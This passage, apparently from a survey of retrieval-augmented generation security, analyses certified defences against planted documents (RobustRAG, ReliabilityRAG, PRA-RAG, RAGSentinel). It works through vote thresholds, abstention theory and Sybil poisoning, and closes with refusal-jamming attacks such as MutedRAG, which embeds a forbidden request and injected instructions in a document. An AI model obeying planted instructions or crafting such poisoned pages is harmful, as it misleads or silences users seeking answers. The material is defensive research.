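| Under 0.6 | Any word that no honest answer contains | Nothing; his one mention gives a count of 1, so the keyword never survives |

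The landlord cannot get "never" into the final prompt, but he can add 2019, 2023 or both to 2021. That leaves four possible prompts. The researchers run the model on all four and certify the question only if every reply contains 2021. If the model answers 2019 when the prompt contains both 2019 and 2021, certification fails, even though the wrong year came from an honest page. With more than 15 keywords in the middle class, there would be over 65,000 prompts, so the procedure does not test them all and sets τ to 0.

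The threshold keeps out new words only while it is greater than the number of planted passages. With α at 0.2 and one planted passage, at least five honest passages have to yield an answer. If only four do, the planted one brings n to 5, the threshold falls to 1, and any word the landlord chooses survives. The proof requires the threshold to be high enough, but the published pseudocode does not check that it is. If the experiments also skipped this check, the certified figures for keyword counting may be too high.

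### Adding up probabilities

The other method works while the model is writing. A language model produces one token at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. RobustRAG runs the model on each passage separately, leaves out passages where "I don't know" has a probability of 99% or more, and adds up each token's probabilities across the remaining passages. If the top token's total leads the runner-up's by more than a margin η, the system writes the top token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any documents.

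A probability cannot exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. For short answers η is 0, and the honest passages' lead must exceed k′ at every token. If the honest passages give "2021" a total of 4.9 and "2019" a total of 1.6, the lead is 3.3, and one planted passage cannot reverse the order.

Longer texts need many such steps, and a near tie at any one of them would invalidate the proof. A larger η prevents this. With η at 4 and one planted passage, an honest lead above 5 always produces the top token, and a lead of 3 or less always produces the token from memory. For leads in between, the attacker can choose which of those two tokens appears but cannot insert a third. The certificate covers both choices at every such step and is based on the worst resulting text.

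The drawback is that more of the text comes from the model's memory. Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, and another model scored them out of 100. Ordinary RAG scored 78, while RobustRAG scored 71 with η at 1 and 63 with η at 4. Raising η from 1 to 4 increased the certified score from about 46 to 51. The 46 is an estimate because the researchers sampled 100 of the possible texts when there were too many to score.

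### What RobustRAG guarantees in practice

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions each from RealtimeQA, which asks about news events, and NQ, using passages from Google Search. With one planted passage among ten, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short answers. Each cell below gives the accuracy without an attack, then the certified accuracy, in per cent.

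| Model and method | RealtimeQA, multiple choice (voting) | RealtimeQA, short answers | NQ, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, keywords | 81 / 71 | 71 / 38 | 61 / 26 |
| Mistral-7B, probabilities | as above | 62 / 37 | 62 / 29 |
| Llama-2-7b, keywords | 78 / 69 | 64 / 34 | 56 / 31 |
| Llama-2-7b, probabilities | as above | 61 / 31 | 53 / 36 |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 76 / 70 | 56 / 38 | 54 / 37 |

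Mistral answers 30% of the NQ questions correctly without any documents, and planted documents can't affect those answers. Ignoring the search results would therefore give a better guarantee than RobustRAG's 26% or 29%. RealtimeQA is a better test, because the models answer only 2% to 8% of its short-answer questions correctly without documents, so the guarantee of 31% to 38% comes almost entirely from the documents.

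The gap between the two numbers in a cell consists of questions that the system answers correctly but cannot prove safe, so an attack on them might or might not succeed. When the researchers planted either an injected instruction or a false text in the style of *PoisonedRAG*, repeated up to ten times in one passage, the attack succeeded on at most 15% of questions. The same attacks succeeded on 37% to 100% of questions against ordinary RAG with the two small models. Neither attack was designed to beat the combining rule. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a paper on attacks with one planted document, reports the most recent test against a defence of this type, with a success rate of 43% on NQ. That result does not contradict the certificates, which did not cover most short-answer questions.

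The guarantee weakens as the attacker gains power. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was above 50% with three planted passages among ten, but zero with five. An attacker who can alter a page that the system already retrieves, such as a Wikipedia article, does more damage than one who adds a page, because the alteration can move a vote from the winning answer to the runner-up. Against one altered passage, Mistral's certified accuracy was 59% on multiple choice and between 13% and 28% on short answers.

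RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The increase was less than tenfold because each of its ten prompts contains only one passage. Adding up probabilities is impractical with a commercial model that returns one token's probabilities per request, and the researchers did not try it with GPT-3.5.

### Larger groups, and questions that need several documents

Larger groups give the model more passages to use for each answer, but each planted passage then corrupts a larger share of the answers. With groups of three, ten passages form four groups, and one planted passage corrupts a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth. In the experiment with Mistral, RealtimeQA and summed probabilities, using groups of three eliminated a loss of seven percentage points in ordinary accuracy, while certified accuracy fell but stayed above zero. With all ten passages in one group, RobustRAG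 becomes ordinary RAG. Larger groups also make the proof longer. Inserting a passage shifts later ones into different groups, so the researchers have to check every position where it could land and take the worst result.

Reading documents separately works poorly for questions that need several of them. Suppose the city's register lists a fine against a company, and only a business directory shows that the landlord owns that company. Neither document answers the tenant's question on its own, so the model outputs "I don't know" for both and the system drops them. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single document can answer. They suggest breaking harder ones into steps and applying RobustRAG to each step.

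Measurements of this loss differ. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without an attack, RobustRAG with Mistral-7B correctly answered 57% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require more than one document, compared with 73% for ordinary RAG. The loss on NQ was smaller, from 71% to 64%. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports 57% for RobustRAG on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, but only 55% for ordinary RAG. The two papers therefore differ on how well the ordinary system combines documents, and if it combines them badly, separating them does not lower accuracy.

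### ReliabilityRAG: keeping the documents that agree

Reducing documents to keywords discards most of their content, and this loss matters most in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. The model then reads the full text of those documents together.

The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document alone, and the system removes any document that yields "I don't know".
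2. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system draws a graph in which each document is a point, and a line joins two documents if the second model puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more.
4. It searches for the largest set of documents with no line between any two of them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
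5. The model answers the question from the documents in that set.

For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do 1, 2 and 5, but 3 contradicts 5, the system keeps 1, 2 and 3 because document 3 ranks above document 5. Rank is useful because search engines have been refined for decades to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. The landlord may get his page into the top ten but is unlikely to outrank the local newspaper. But rank only breaks ties, so a larger set of low-ranked documents still beats a smaller set of high-ranked ones.

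The search in step 4 tries every subset of the documents. With twenty documents, it checks about a million subsets in milliseconds, but each additional document doubles the number. For longer lists, the researchers draw small random samples of documents, favouring high-ranked ones. The model answers from each sample, and the contradiction check compares these answers.

With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of ordinary RAG's quality and resisted injected instructions better than RobustRAG. Each cell gives the results without an attack, with the planted document ranked first, and with it ranked tenth, in that order. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies, which are scored out of 100.

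| Method | RealtimeQA | NQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 / 49 / 64 | 67 / 31 / 41 | 81 / 66 / 10 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 / 68 / 70 | 60 / 58 / 59 | 61 / 60 / 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 66 / 60 / 65 | 80 / 78 / 79 |

The gain is clearest for the biographies, since a handful of keywords is a poor basis for writing several paragraphs. With Mistral-7B, answering a question took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.17, mostly because the model first had to read each document separately.

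### What the theorem assumes

If the contradiction checker made no mistakes and fewer than half the documents were planted, the largest set would be exactly the honest documents. The honest documents would all agree with one another, and any set containing a planted document could not include any honest ones.

The main theorem of Shen and colleagues allows for errors. Let m = k − k′ be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the checker reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. The theorem requires that k′ is at most k/5 and that

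ε₁ < μ/m  and  ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some μ between 0 and ½ and some δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. If k is large enough, the chance that the chosen set contains a planted document then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

In the proof, most honest documents stay together in one large set because false alarms are rare. A planted document can join that set only if the checker misses its contradiction with every honest document there. If ε₂ is 0.2 and the set contains five honest documents, the chance that the checker misses all five contradictions is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

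These conditions are hard to meet. With ten documents, two of them planted, and μ = ¼, ε₁ has to be below about 3% and ε₂ below about 23%. The limit on ε₁ falls as the number of documents rises, so a system that retrieves more documents needs a more accurate checker. The checker in the experiments was right about 91% of the time on ordinary test sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Those scores do not translate directly into ε₁ and ε₂, but they make it doubtful that the theorem applies.

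The multiplication in the proof is also valid only if the checker's errors are independent. An attacker can try to make the errors occur together by planting an answer that contradicts none of the others. Shen and colleagues tested this by planting instructions to give both the right answer and the wrong one, joined by "or". In the version with 50 documents and sampling, a top-ranked planted document then reached the final set on 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the right answer from the pair. A planted document could also be harmless alone but harmful when read with others. RobustRAG with groups of one never puts two documents in the same prompt, but ReliabilityRAG does so in its last step.

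To test small numbers of documents, the researchers simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 0.05 and ε₂ at 0.2 or 0.4. They report that planted documents almost never entered a largest set until there were more than about 3 among 10, or about 7 among 20. Every setting breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions, so the method seems to work in cases the theorem doesn't cover. However, this summary understates the effect of the higher error rate. With 3 planted documents among 10, the calculated risk that planted documents enter a largest set is roughly 2% when ε₂ is 0.2 and nearly 20% when it is 0.4.

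In another experiment, much of the protection appeared to come from reading fewer documents, which often leaves out the planted one by chance, rather than from the contradiction check. The researchers reversed the check's verdicts at random. At a reversal rate of 50%, which makes the check no better than chance, Mistral still answered 51% to 55% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack, compared with 65% to 67% at a rate of 10%. Ordinary RAG scored 49% with the planted document ranked first and 12% with it ranked tenth.

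### When most documents have no answer

ReliabilityRAG removes documents that yield "I don't know" before it builds the graph. Shen and colleagues describe this as a convenience that keeps irrelevant pages from forming the largest set, but it also reduces the number of honest documents in the graph alongside a planted one. On average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question, and 31% for an NQ question, contained the correct answer word for word. If three of nine honest documents yield an answer, a single planted document makes up a quarter of the graph, which is more than the fifth the theorem allows, even though the attacker controls only a tenth of the retrieved documents.

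The same problem may explain a gap between theory and results in the sampling version. The researchers calculate that if planted documents carry 10% of the total weight and each sample contains two documents, the probability that a sample contains no planted documents is 0.9² = 0.81. With 20 samples, the chance that at least half contain none is then at least 98%. In the experiments, the top-ranked of 50 documents carried almost exactly 10% of the weight, but a planted document in that position reached the final selection on 61% of questions, which is a failure by the theorem's definition. The researchers point out that removing irrelevant documents leaves the planted one with a larger share of the weight. Some of these failures were harmless, since the attack produced its chosen answer on only about 22% of questions.

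In tests that gave every honest document a correct answer, ReliabilityRAG held up better against several planted documents than RobustRAG did. With four planted documents among ten on RealtimeQA, it answered about 52% of questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG's keyword counting.

### Certificates from 2026

Newer defences also come with proofs, but they prove different things. Tan and colleagues designed PRA-RAG to avoid running the model once per document. It retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 combinations of three. Most of the combinations (35) are clean if one document is planted, but only 20 are if two are planted. The system turns each combination into a vector, finds the one with more than half of the others packed most closely around it, and gives the model a weighted average of that combination's document vectors.

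The proof limits the angle by which planted documents can move the chosen vector. With Mistral-7B on NQ and a *PoisonedRAG* text, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so a 70-degree limit still allows a large change in meaning, and it does not ensure that the answer stays correct. In tests, though, the attack succeeded on 1% of questions with PRA-RAG, compared with 9% with RobustRAG, although RobustRAG answered slightly more questions correctly (66% against 62%). PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG about 27. With blocker documents, accuracy on NQ was 57%, close to the 60% without an attack.

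RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, certifies the choice of documents. A separate model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system records how each document changes the model's internal activations. It subtracts the change common to all the documents and keeps the half of the documents whose remaining changes are closest to the consensus. The researchers prove that this half contains no planted document if planted documents are a minority, the changes from honest documents are close together, and the change from every planted document is far enough from all of the honest ones.

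The last condition assumes something about text that the attacker has not yet written, so nobody can check it in advance. RobustRAG's voting certificate needs no such assumption, because each page counts as one vote whatever it says. With one planted document among ten, attacks on RAGSentinel succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions. With four planted documents, wrong answers outnumbered right ones, even though most of the documents were still honest.

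These methods still commonly require a majority of honest sources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which adds a vote to two earlier filters, states this requirement explicitly. The same problem arises when the documents belong to several organisations and a central hub sees only what each one reports. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026), the hub returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, even if some organisations misreport. The hub sets its cutoff using questions with known answers. This assumes that the same organisations are honest for those questions and for the new one.

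## What agreement among documents can guarantee when refusing is allowed

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG depend on honest documents agreeing with one another, and their certificates concern wrong answers. If a system is allowed to refuse, an attacker may also be able to force it to refuse, and a rule that prevents wrong answers can make this easier. Counting votes shows how many honest documents a system needs to avoid both wrong answers and forced refusals.

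### How many votes an answer needs

Suppose a system reads k passages separately and gets an answer or "I don't know" from each. Before an attack, h honest passages support the right answer, and at most e honest passages support the same wrong answer. An attacker plants f passages, which may push f honest ones out of the top k. The system gives the most common answer if at least t passages support it. It refuses if fewer do or if there is a tie.

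A wrong answer can collect at most f votes from planted passages and e from honest ones that err. A planted answer therefore cannot win if

t > f + e

In the worst case, every planted passage pushes out one that supports the right answer, which leaves h − f votes. The right answer survives if these votes reach the threshold and outnumber those for any wrong answer:

h − f ≥ t  and  h − f > f + e

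If no honest passage is wrong, the lowest threshold that rules out a planted answer is t = f + 1, and both conditions then become h ≥ 2f + 1. The system needs three supporting passages to withstand one planted passage and seven to withstand three.

In the tenant's case, suppose the city's register, a newspaper and a tenants' association all report the fine, and the system requires two votes for an answer. The landlord's page may displace one of the three, but the other two still produce a "yes". If only the register and the newspaper report the fine, the page can displace one of them and force a refusal, because only one "yes" vote is left. The page cannot produce a "no" in either case, because it has only one vote.

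Some retrieved passages may be irrelevant, so h can be much smaller than k. If the planted passages push out only irrelevant ones, the requirement drops to f + 1 supporting passages.

### What a higher threshold costs

The table shows how many passages an attacker must plant when seven honest passages support the right answer and none supports a wrong one. The last column is for a different question, which no honest passage answers.

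| Votes required (t) | To stop the right answer | To produce a wrong answer | To produce an answer where there was no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Raising the vote threshold from one to four has no downside on the well-supported question, because the attacker has to outvote the honest passages anyway. It helps a great deal on the question without evidence, where a threshold of one lets a single planted page make the system answer when it should abstain. Above four, each additional vote required means the attacker needs one more planted passage to produce a wrong answer but one fewer to force a refusal.

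If a system refuses whenever passages contradict each other, a single planted denial can make it refuse, however many honest passages agree. It would also refuse often without an attack. If ten passages each give an answer and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about 40% of the time.

### The same reasoning applied to RobustRAG's keywords

In RobustRAG's keyword method, the number of votes a keyword needs depends on n, the number of answers other than "I don't know". The threshold is min(αn, β), which comes to 0.2n for short answers with ten passages. Xiang and colleagues let the threshold fall with n so that the system would not discard every keyword when few passages yield an answer. Their paper does not discuss what this means for refusals, but one can work it out from the formula.

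Suppose no evidence answers the tenant's question, so nine honest passages yield "I don't know", and the landlord's page yields "never fined". Then n is 1 and the threshold is 0.2. The landlord's words pass it and are the only keywords the model receives, so one planted page has suppressed the abstention. A minimum threshold of two would prevent this, but the system would also discard a correct answer found in only one honest passage.

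The rule can also remove a correct answer. Suppose five of ten passages yield answers and only one gives the year of the fine. The threshold is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the rule keeps the year. If a planted page replaces one of the five passages without answers and yields any answer at all, even an irrelevant one, the number of answers rises to 6 and the threshold to 1.2, so the rule removes the year. Words that several answers share, such as the landlord's name, stay in the prompt. The model then has to refuse, guess or rely on its memory.

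A blocker document does not have this effect, because RobustRAG discards "I don't know" answers. At most, the blocker takes the place of an honest passage. An attacker would do better with a page that produces junk. The certificates remain valid because the procedure recalculates the threshold for each possible number of planted answers and certifies the question only if the model also answers correctly without the year.

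Two planted passages can always get a shared word into the final prompt at these settings, because the threshold is never above 2. The model receives the surviving keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so the prompt doesn't show that "2021" came from eight passages and "never" from two. For biographies, the researchers used α = 0.4 and β = 4, which keeps out a word found only in two planted passages as long as at least four honest ones yield answers. But if all ten passages yield answers, a true fact must appear in at least four of them to be kept.

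### When refusing is worth its cost

The best threshold depends on how much harm each failure does. Let c be the cost of a wrong answer, r the cost of refusing, and p the chance that the answer is right. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, so the system should answer when this is less than r, or

p > 1 − r/c

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a refusal, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%. This rule follows from a model by C. K. Chow in which every refusal has a fixed penalty. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) extended that model to inputs chosen by an adversary.

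Many researchers regard refusal as the safer failure. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a doctor who declines to diagnose unfamiliar symptoms and a self-driving car that hands control to the driver. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) adds content moderation, where a refusal can trigger human review or a cautious default. Unlike a confident wrong answer, a refusal also lets the user know to look elsewhere.

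In all these examples, someone or something takes over after the refusal. A search assistant often has no such backup, and a tenant who gets no answer may sign the lease anyway. Kalai and Kanade note that human follow-up takes resources, and that refusals can be unfair to a person or group. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) likewise warn in *Beyond Perturbations* that refusals can do harm when they fall unevenly, for instance on people who are underrepresented in the training data.

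These objections are stronger under attack because the attacker chooses which questions to block. Refusals may do little harm on average, but the landlord will block the question whose answer matters most to the tenant. An operator who sets r based on ordinary refusals would underestimate the harm from an attack. Refusal is a safe default when someone follows up on it or when a wrong answer would be far worse, but many searches meet neither condition.

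### What learning theory proves about abstaining

Learning theorists have studied how few mistakes and unnecessary refusals are possible when an adversary chooses some of a system's inputs. In their basic model, a learner gives yes-or-no answers, and the true answers follow a fixed rule from a known class. The results depend on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every combination of yes and no. For rules of the form "yes above some cut-off", d is 1.

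Goldwasser and colleagues give the learner n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test examples. The adversary may replace any of the test examples with anything, even after seeing the trained classifier, but the true rule stays the same. Refusing everything would avoid all mistakes, so the researchers also limit refusals on the test examples as they were before the adversary changed them.

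Their algorithm looks for another rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test examples. It refuses the inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until no such rule remains. The true rule also fits the training examples, so if the classifier were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would be such a rule and the search would not have stopped. The algorithm refuses few of the original test examples because they come from the same distribution as the training examples, none of which it refuses.

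With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of mistakes and the rate of refusals on original examples are each at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 6%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can make the sum of the two rates shrink faster than √(d/n).

Kalai and Kanade assign a fixed penalty to every refusal instead of limiting the two rates separately. Their method's average loss is at most that penalty times the share of altered inputs, plus a term of about 0.4% for the same d, n and δ. Each altered input therefore adds at most the penalty for one refusal. The bound still allows an adversary who alters 1% of the inputs to force a refusal on every altered input.

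Both algorithms rely on a subroutine that can be very slow, because it must find the best-fitting rule in the class. A simpler system might accept or reject the whole test set at once, but *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, if nothing is known about the training distribution, an efficient method for rejecting whole sets would also yield an efficient method for rejecting single inputs. Rejecting single inputs is already known to be intractable even for rules that divide inputs with a flat boundary, so rejecting whole sets is intractable for them too.

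### Learning one input at a time

Goel and colleagues removed the need to see all the test inputs in advance. In each of T rounds, the learner sees one input, answers or abstains, and then learns the true label. Some inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary injects the rest, but the learner isn't told which are which. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution.

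Their learner keeps all the rules that fit the labels seen so far. For a new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were "yes" and if it were "no". If much would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake removes much of its uncertainty. If the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs, its mistakes and counted abstentions together grow only in proportion to d² log T, however many inputs the adversary injects.

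For an unknown distribution, Goel and colleagues had results only for classes with d = 1 and for box-shaped rules, with errors growing roughly as √T. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, corrected parts of their reasoning for this case. It also extended the known-distribution method to randomly wrong labels, but only for cut-off rules.

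Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, then proved that not knowing the distribution makes some errors unavoidable. They divide the rounds into about √T blocks and make one block, chosen at random, genuine. The learner cannot tell which block is genuine, so each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of counting as an error, and they design the labels so that each answer has a similar chance of being wrong. Over T rounds, the expected errors add up to about √T whatever the learner does.

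Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class with finite d when the distribution is unknown, provided the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues closed the gap between the best known algorithms and the proven limits in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, their learner makes on the order of Tᵅ mistakes and dT¹⁻ᵅ counted abstentions, and no learner can beat this by more than a constant factor on every class. They also reduced the number of mistakes to the order of d log T when the distribution is known.

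The table applies their formulas to a million rounds with d = 1. The figures for an unknown distribution leave out constant factors.

| What the learner knows and prefers | Mistakes | Abstentions on genuine inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the distribution | At most 48 | At most 2 on average |
| Does not know it; balances the two errors (α = ½) | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Does not know it; avoids mistakes (α = ¼) | About 32 | About 32,000 |

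A learner that does not know the distribution can reduce one error only by increasing the other, as with the vote threshold. The guarantees are weaker against an adversary who adapts to the learner's replies, as the landlord could by testing a public assistant. Blanchard and colleagues have near-optimal results against this kind of adversary only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

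These theorems do not apply directly to RAG. They assume that a rule from a limited class determines every true answer, and most also assume that the learner receives correct labels as it goes. Blanchard and colleagues show that the learner can do nearly as well without seeing the label after it abstains, but a RAG system seldom learns whether the answers it gives are right.

Some models also don't penalize abstaining on injected inputs. If the input is the question together with its retrieved documents, any input with a planted document is an injected one. The learner would then incur no penalty if a jamming attack blocked every targeted question, even though the tenant asked a genuine question and got no answer. We can therefore learn little about forced refusals from these models. Kalai and Kanade do penalize forced refusals, but their guarantee does not prevent them.

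### When sources copy one another

Counting votes this way assumes that honest mistakes are rare and independent. If three news sites reprint the same false report that the landlord was never fined, e is 3. To also withstand one planted page, the system then needs a threshold of at least five votes instead of two, and at least six passages that support the right answer instead of three. Copying can also make support for the right answer look stronger than it is. Six sites that repeat the city's register give six votes, but an error in the register would make all six wrong.

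Nobody can reliably detect this from the text alone, as Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves with a simple example. Two sources are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand, and both say "yes". If they are independent, the chance that "yes" is correct is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

If one source copied the other, the probability that their shared answer is correct is still 70%. The replies look the same whether the sources are independent or one is a copy, so any estimate based only on the replies must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two cases. When a wrong answer is five times as bad as a refusal, the system should answer only if this probability is above 80%, so it should answer if the sources are independent and refuse if one is a copy.

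Bara also tested how much repetition inflates confidence. A small language model estimated the revenue of fictional companies from short memos, and a formula combined its estimates into a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent. With 16 estimates, each from a different memo with its own evidence, the range contained the true figure 93% of the time.

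In Bara's statistical model, m equally reliable reports with correlation ρ carry as much evidence as m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones. His measurements imply a ρ of about 0.81 for repeated readings of one memo, so 32 readings carry about as much evidence as 1.2 independent reports. Removing reports with similar wording did not correct for this correlation. Rewording the reports changed the number of groups his duplicate filter found by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by 0.04.

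### When one attacker controls many documents

In the vote count, f is the number of planted passages, which can be much larger than the number of attackers. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one participant poses as many. Defences that rely on an honest majority fail as f grows. For example, Quan and colleagues report that RAGSentinel's accuracy on NQ fell to 31% when five of ten documents were planted.

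A filter for near-identical pages stops only attackers who reuse the same wording. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) had a language model write groups of six differently worded passages that supported the same wrong answer. A filter based on shared words caught every group of identical copies but none of the varied groups. A filter based on meaning caught 86% of the varied groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of pairs of genuine passages on the same topic. Catching 99% of the varied groups meant wrongly flagging 12% of those pairs.

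They then gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, six planted passages, two that supported the right answer and two others. It gave the attacker's answer to 23% of questions when the planted passages varied, but only 4% when they were copies. With copies, it refused 38% of the questions and gave another wrong answer to 41%. A vote among separately read passages would do worse here, because the planted answer would win by six votes to two at any threshold up to six. Reading passages separately protects against a few planted documents, but an attacker who can plant many can reliably win.

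The benchmark also shows that similar planted passages can make models refuse more or less often. When the passages competed with ordinary search results, all five models tested refused less often than on clean results, by 2 to 12 percentage points. When the researchers made sure that two passages supporting the right answer were present, four of the five refused more often than on clean results. Planted passages probably supply an answer when the search found none, but conflict with good evidence when it exists. The usual attack success rate misses both effects because it counts only the attacker's chosen answer.

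An operator could allow one vote per owner or original source instead of one per page. That requires reliable records of where each page came from, and the landlord has an incentive to register his six websites under different names. Bara adds that even accurate records cannot prove independence, because two sources with no recorded connection may still rely on the same unrecorded source.

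## 2025: planted text that sets off a model's own safety rules

Many blocker documents from 2024, including those used for jamming, suggested that information was missing so that the model would refuse. This approach has difficulty when a genuine document in the same prompt contains the answer. In 2025, two groups of researchers instead planted text that made a harmless question look dangerous. A genuine document offers less protection against this attack, because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even when it could answer them. In Wen and colleagues' formula, the attacker lowers the score for human values and doesn't need to change the score for answerability.

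### A forbidden request inside a document

Suo and colleagues described one such attack, MutedRAG, in *Hoist with His Own Petard* in April 2025. The attacker puts a request that models learn to refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions, into a document. The model refuses that request, and the user receives the refusal instead of an answer.

Each planted text has one part, P, to get it retrieved and another, S, to make the model refuse. S contains a request from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 requests that models should refuse. A model might ignore this request and answer the user from the other documents, so the researchers added a prompt injection, short phrases around the request that present it as the question to answer. MutedRAG therefore relies on the model following the injected instruction as well as on its safety training.

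An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the target question as P, as in *PoisonedRAG*, and plants one text per question. With a copy of the retriever, he can make one text serve several questions. He first groups the questions by similarity:

Cᵢ = { Qⱼ : sim(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) ≥ θ }

Each question joins only one group, and the main tests set θ to 0.95. Starting from the question at the centre of a group, a program tries out changes to the wording and scores each candidate:

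S_total = S_sim + α · S_nat

Here S_sim is the candidate's average similarity to the questions in the group, S_nat is a language model's rating of how natural the candidate sounds, and α is the weight of that rating. Only P has to suit the group, because a forbidden request can cause a refusal whatever the user asked. The landlord could collect the ways tenants might ask about fines and write one text for all of them.

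### How many questions MutedRAG blocked

Suo and colleagues tested eight models on far more questions than earlier papers had used. They excluded questions that the system did not answer on a clean database, leaving 4,232 from HotpotQA, 2,995 from NQ and 6,070 from MS-MARCO. The system retrieved five documents. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent, first with one text per question and then with shared texts.

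| Model | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 97 / 95 | 69 / 56 | 58 / 34 |
| Llama-2-13b | 91 / 91 | 63 / 53 | 65 / 36 |
| Gemini | 91 / 90 | 52 / 50 | 48 / 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 / 92 | 69 / 55 | 45 / 28 |
| GPT-4 | 79 / 79 | 25 / 30 | 25 / 19 |
| Vicuna-7b | 95 / 92 | 48 / 36 | 45 / 24 |
| Vicuna-13b | 93 / 88 | 41 / 37 | 43 / 26 |
| Vicuna-33b | 65 / 73 | 32 / 30 | 26 / 19 |

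For comparison, the researchers kept the retrieval part and replaced the forbidden request with a passage, written by GPT-4, suggesting that the answer was unavailable. On NQ, these passages blocked 64% of questions with Llama-2-7b, almost as many as MutedRAG, but only 4% with GPT-4. On HotpotQA, they blocked 2% with GPT-4, compared with MutedRAG's 79%. GPT-4 could usually answer despite a claim that the answer was unavailable, but it was much worse at ignoring a forbidden request.

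Using the same text for several questions saved the attacker much work only on HotpotQA, where 785 texts reached an average of 5.3 questions each. The average was 1.4 on NQ and barely above 1 on MS-MARCO. The paper's summary cites success rates above 60% with fewer than one text per question, but the attack achieved both only on HotpotQA.

The success rates on HotpotQA are probably also higher than a single planted text would achieve. The researchers put all the planted texts into the database at once, and many HotpotQA questions have similar vectors, so a search for one question may also have returned several texts written for others. This would explain why the attack succeeded more often when the system retrieved more documents, which the researchers attribute to the strength of their texts. With a version of the retriever fine-tuned on MS-MARCO, a planted text still reached the top five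 almost every time, but success with GPT-3.5 fell from 95% to 64%, so the other retrieved documents clearly matter. For a landlord with one page, the NQ and MS-MARCO results are a better guide.

The attacker would not need to know the question's exact wording, though. When GPT-4 rephrased the HotpotQA questions, the attack's success rate with GPT-3.5 rose from 95% to 97%.

It is hard to tell how many of these refusals came from safety training. The count includes replies such as "I don't know", and the researchers did not test the diverting phrases with a harmless request instead of the forbidden one. The forbidden request probably mattered for GPT-4, because the instruction to ignore all context rarely made GPT-4 refuse in the BadRAG experiments.

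### A false warning about the other documents

*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language benchmark of attacks on RAG, includes an attack called "white denial of service". It plants a safety warning that falsely claims the other evidence is distorted, which is less conspicuous than a request for bomb-making instructions in a page about rental housing. If the evidence really were distorted, declining to answer would be an abstention, but the warning presents it as a matter of safety.

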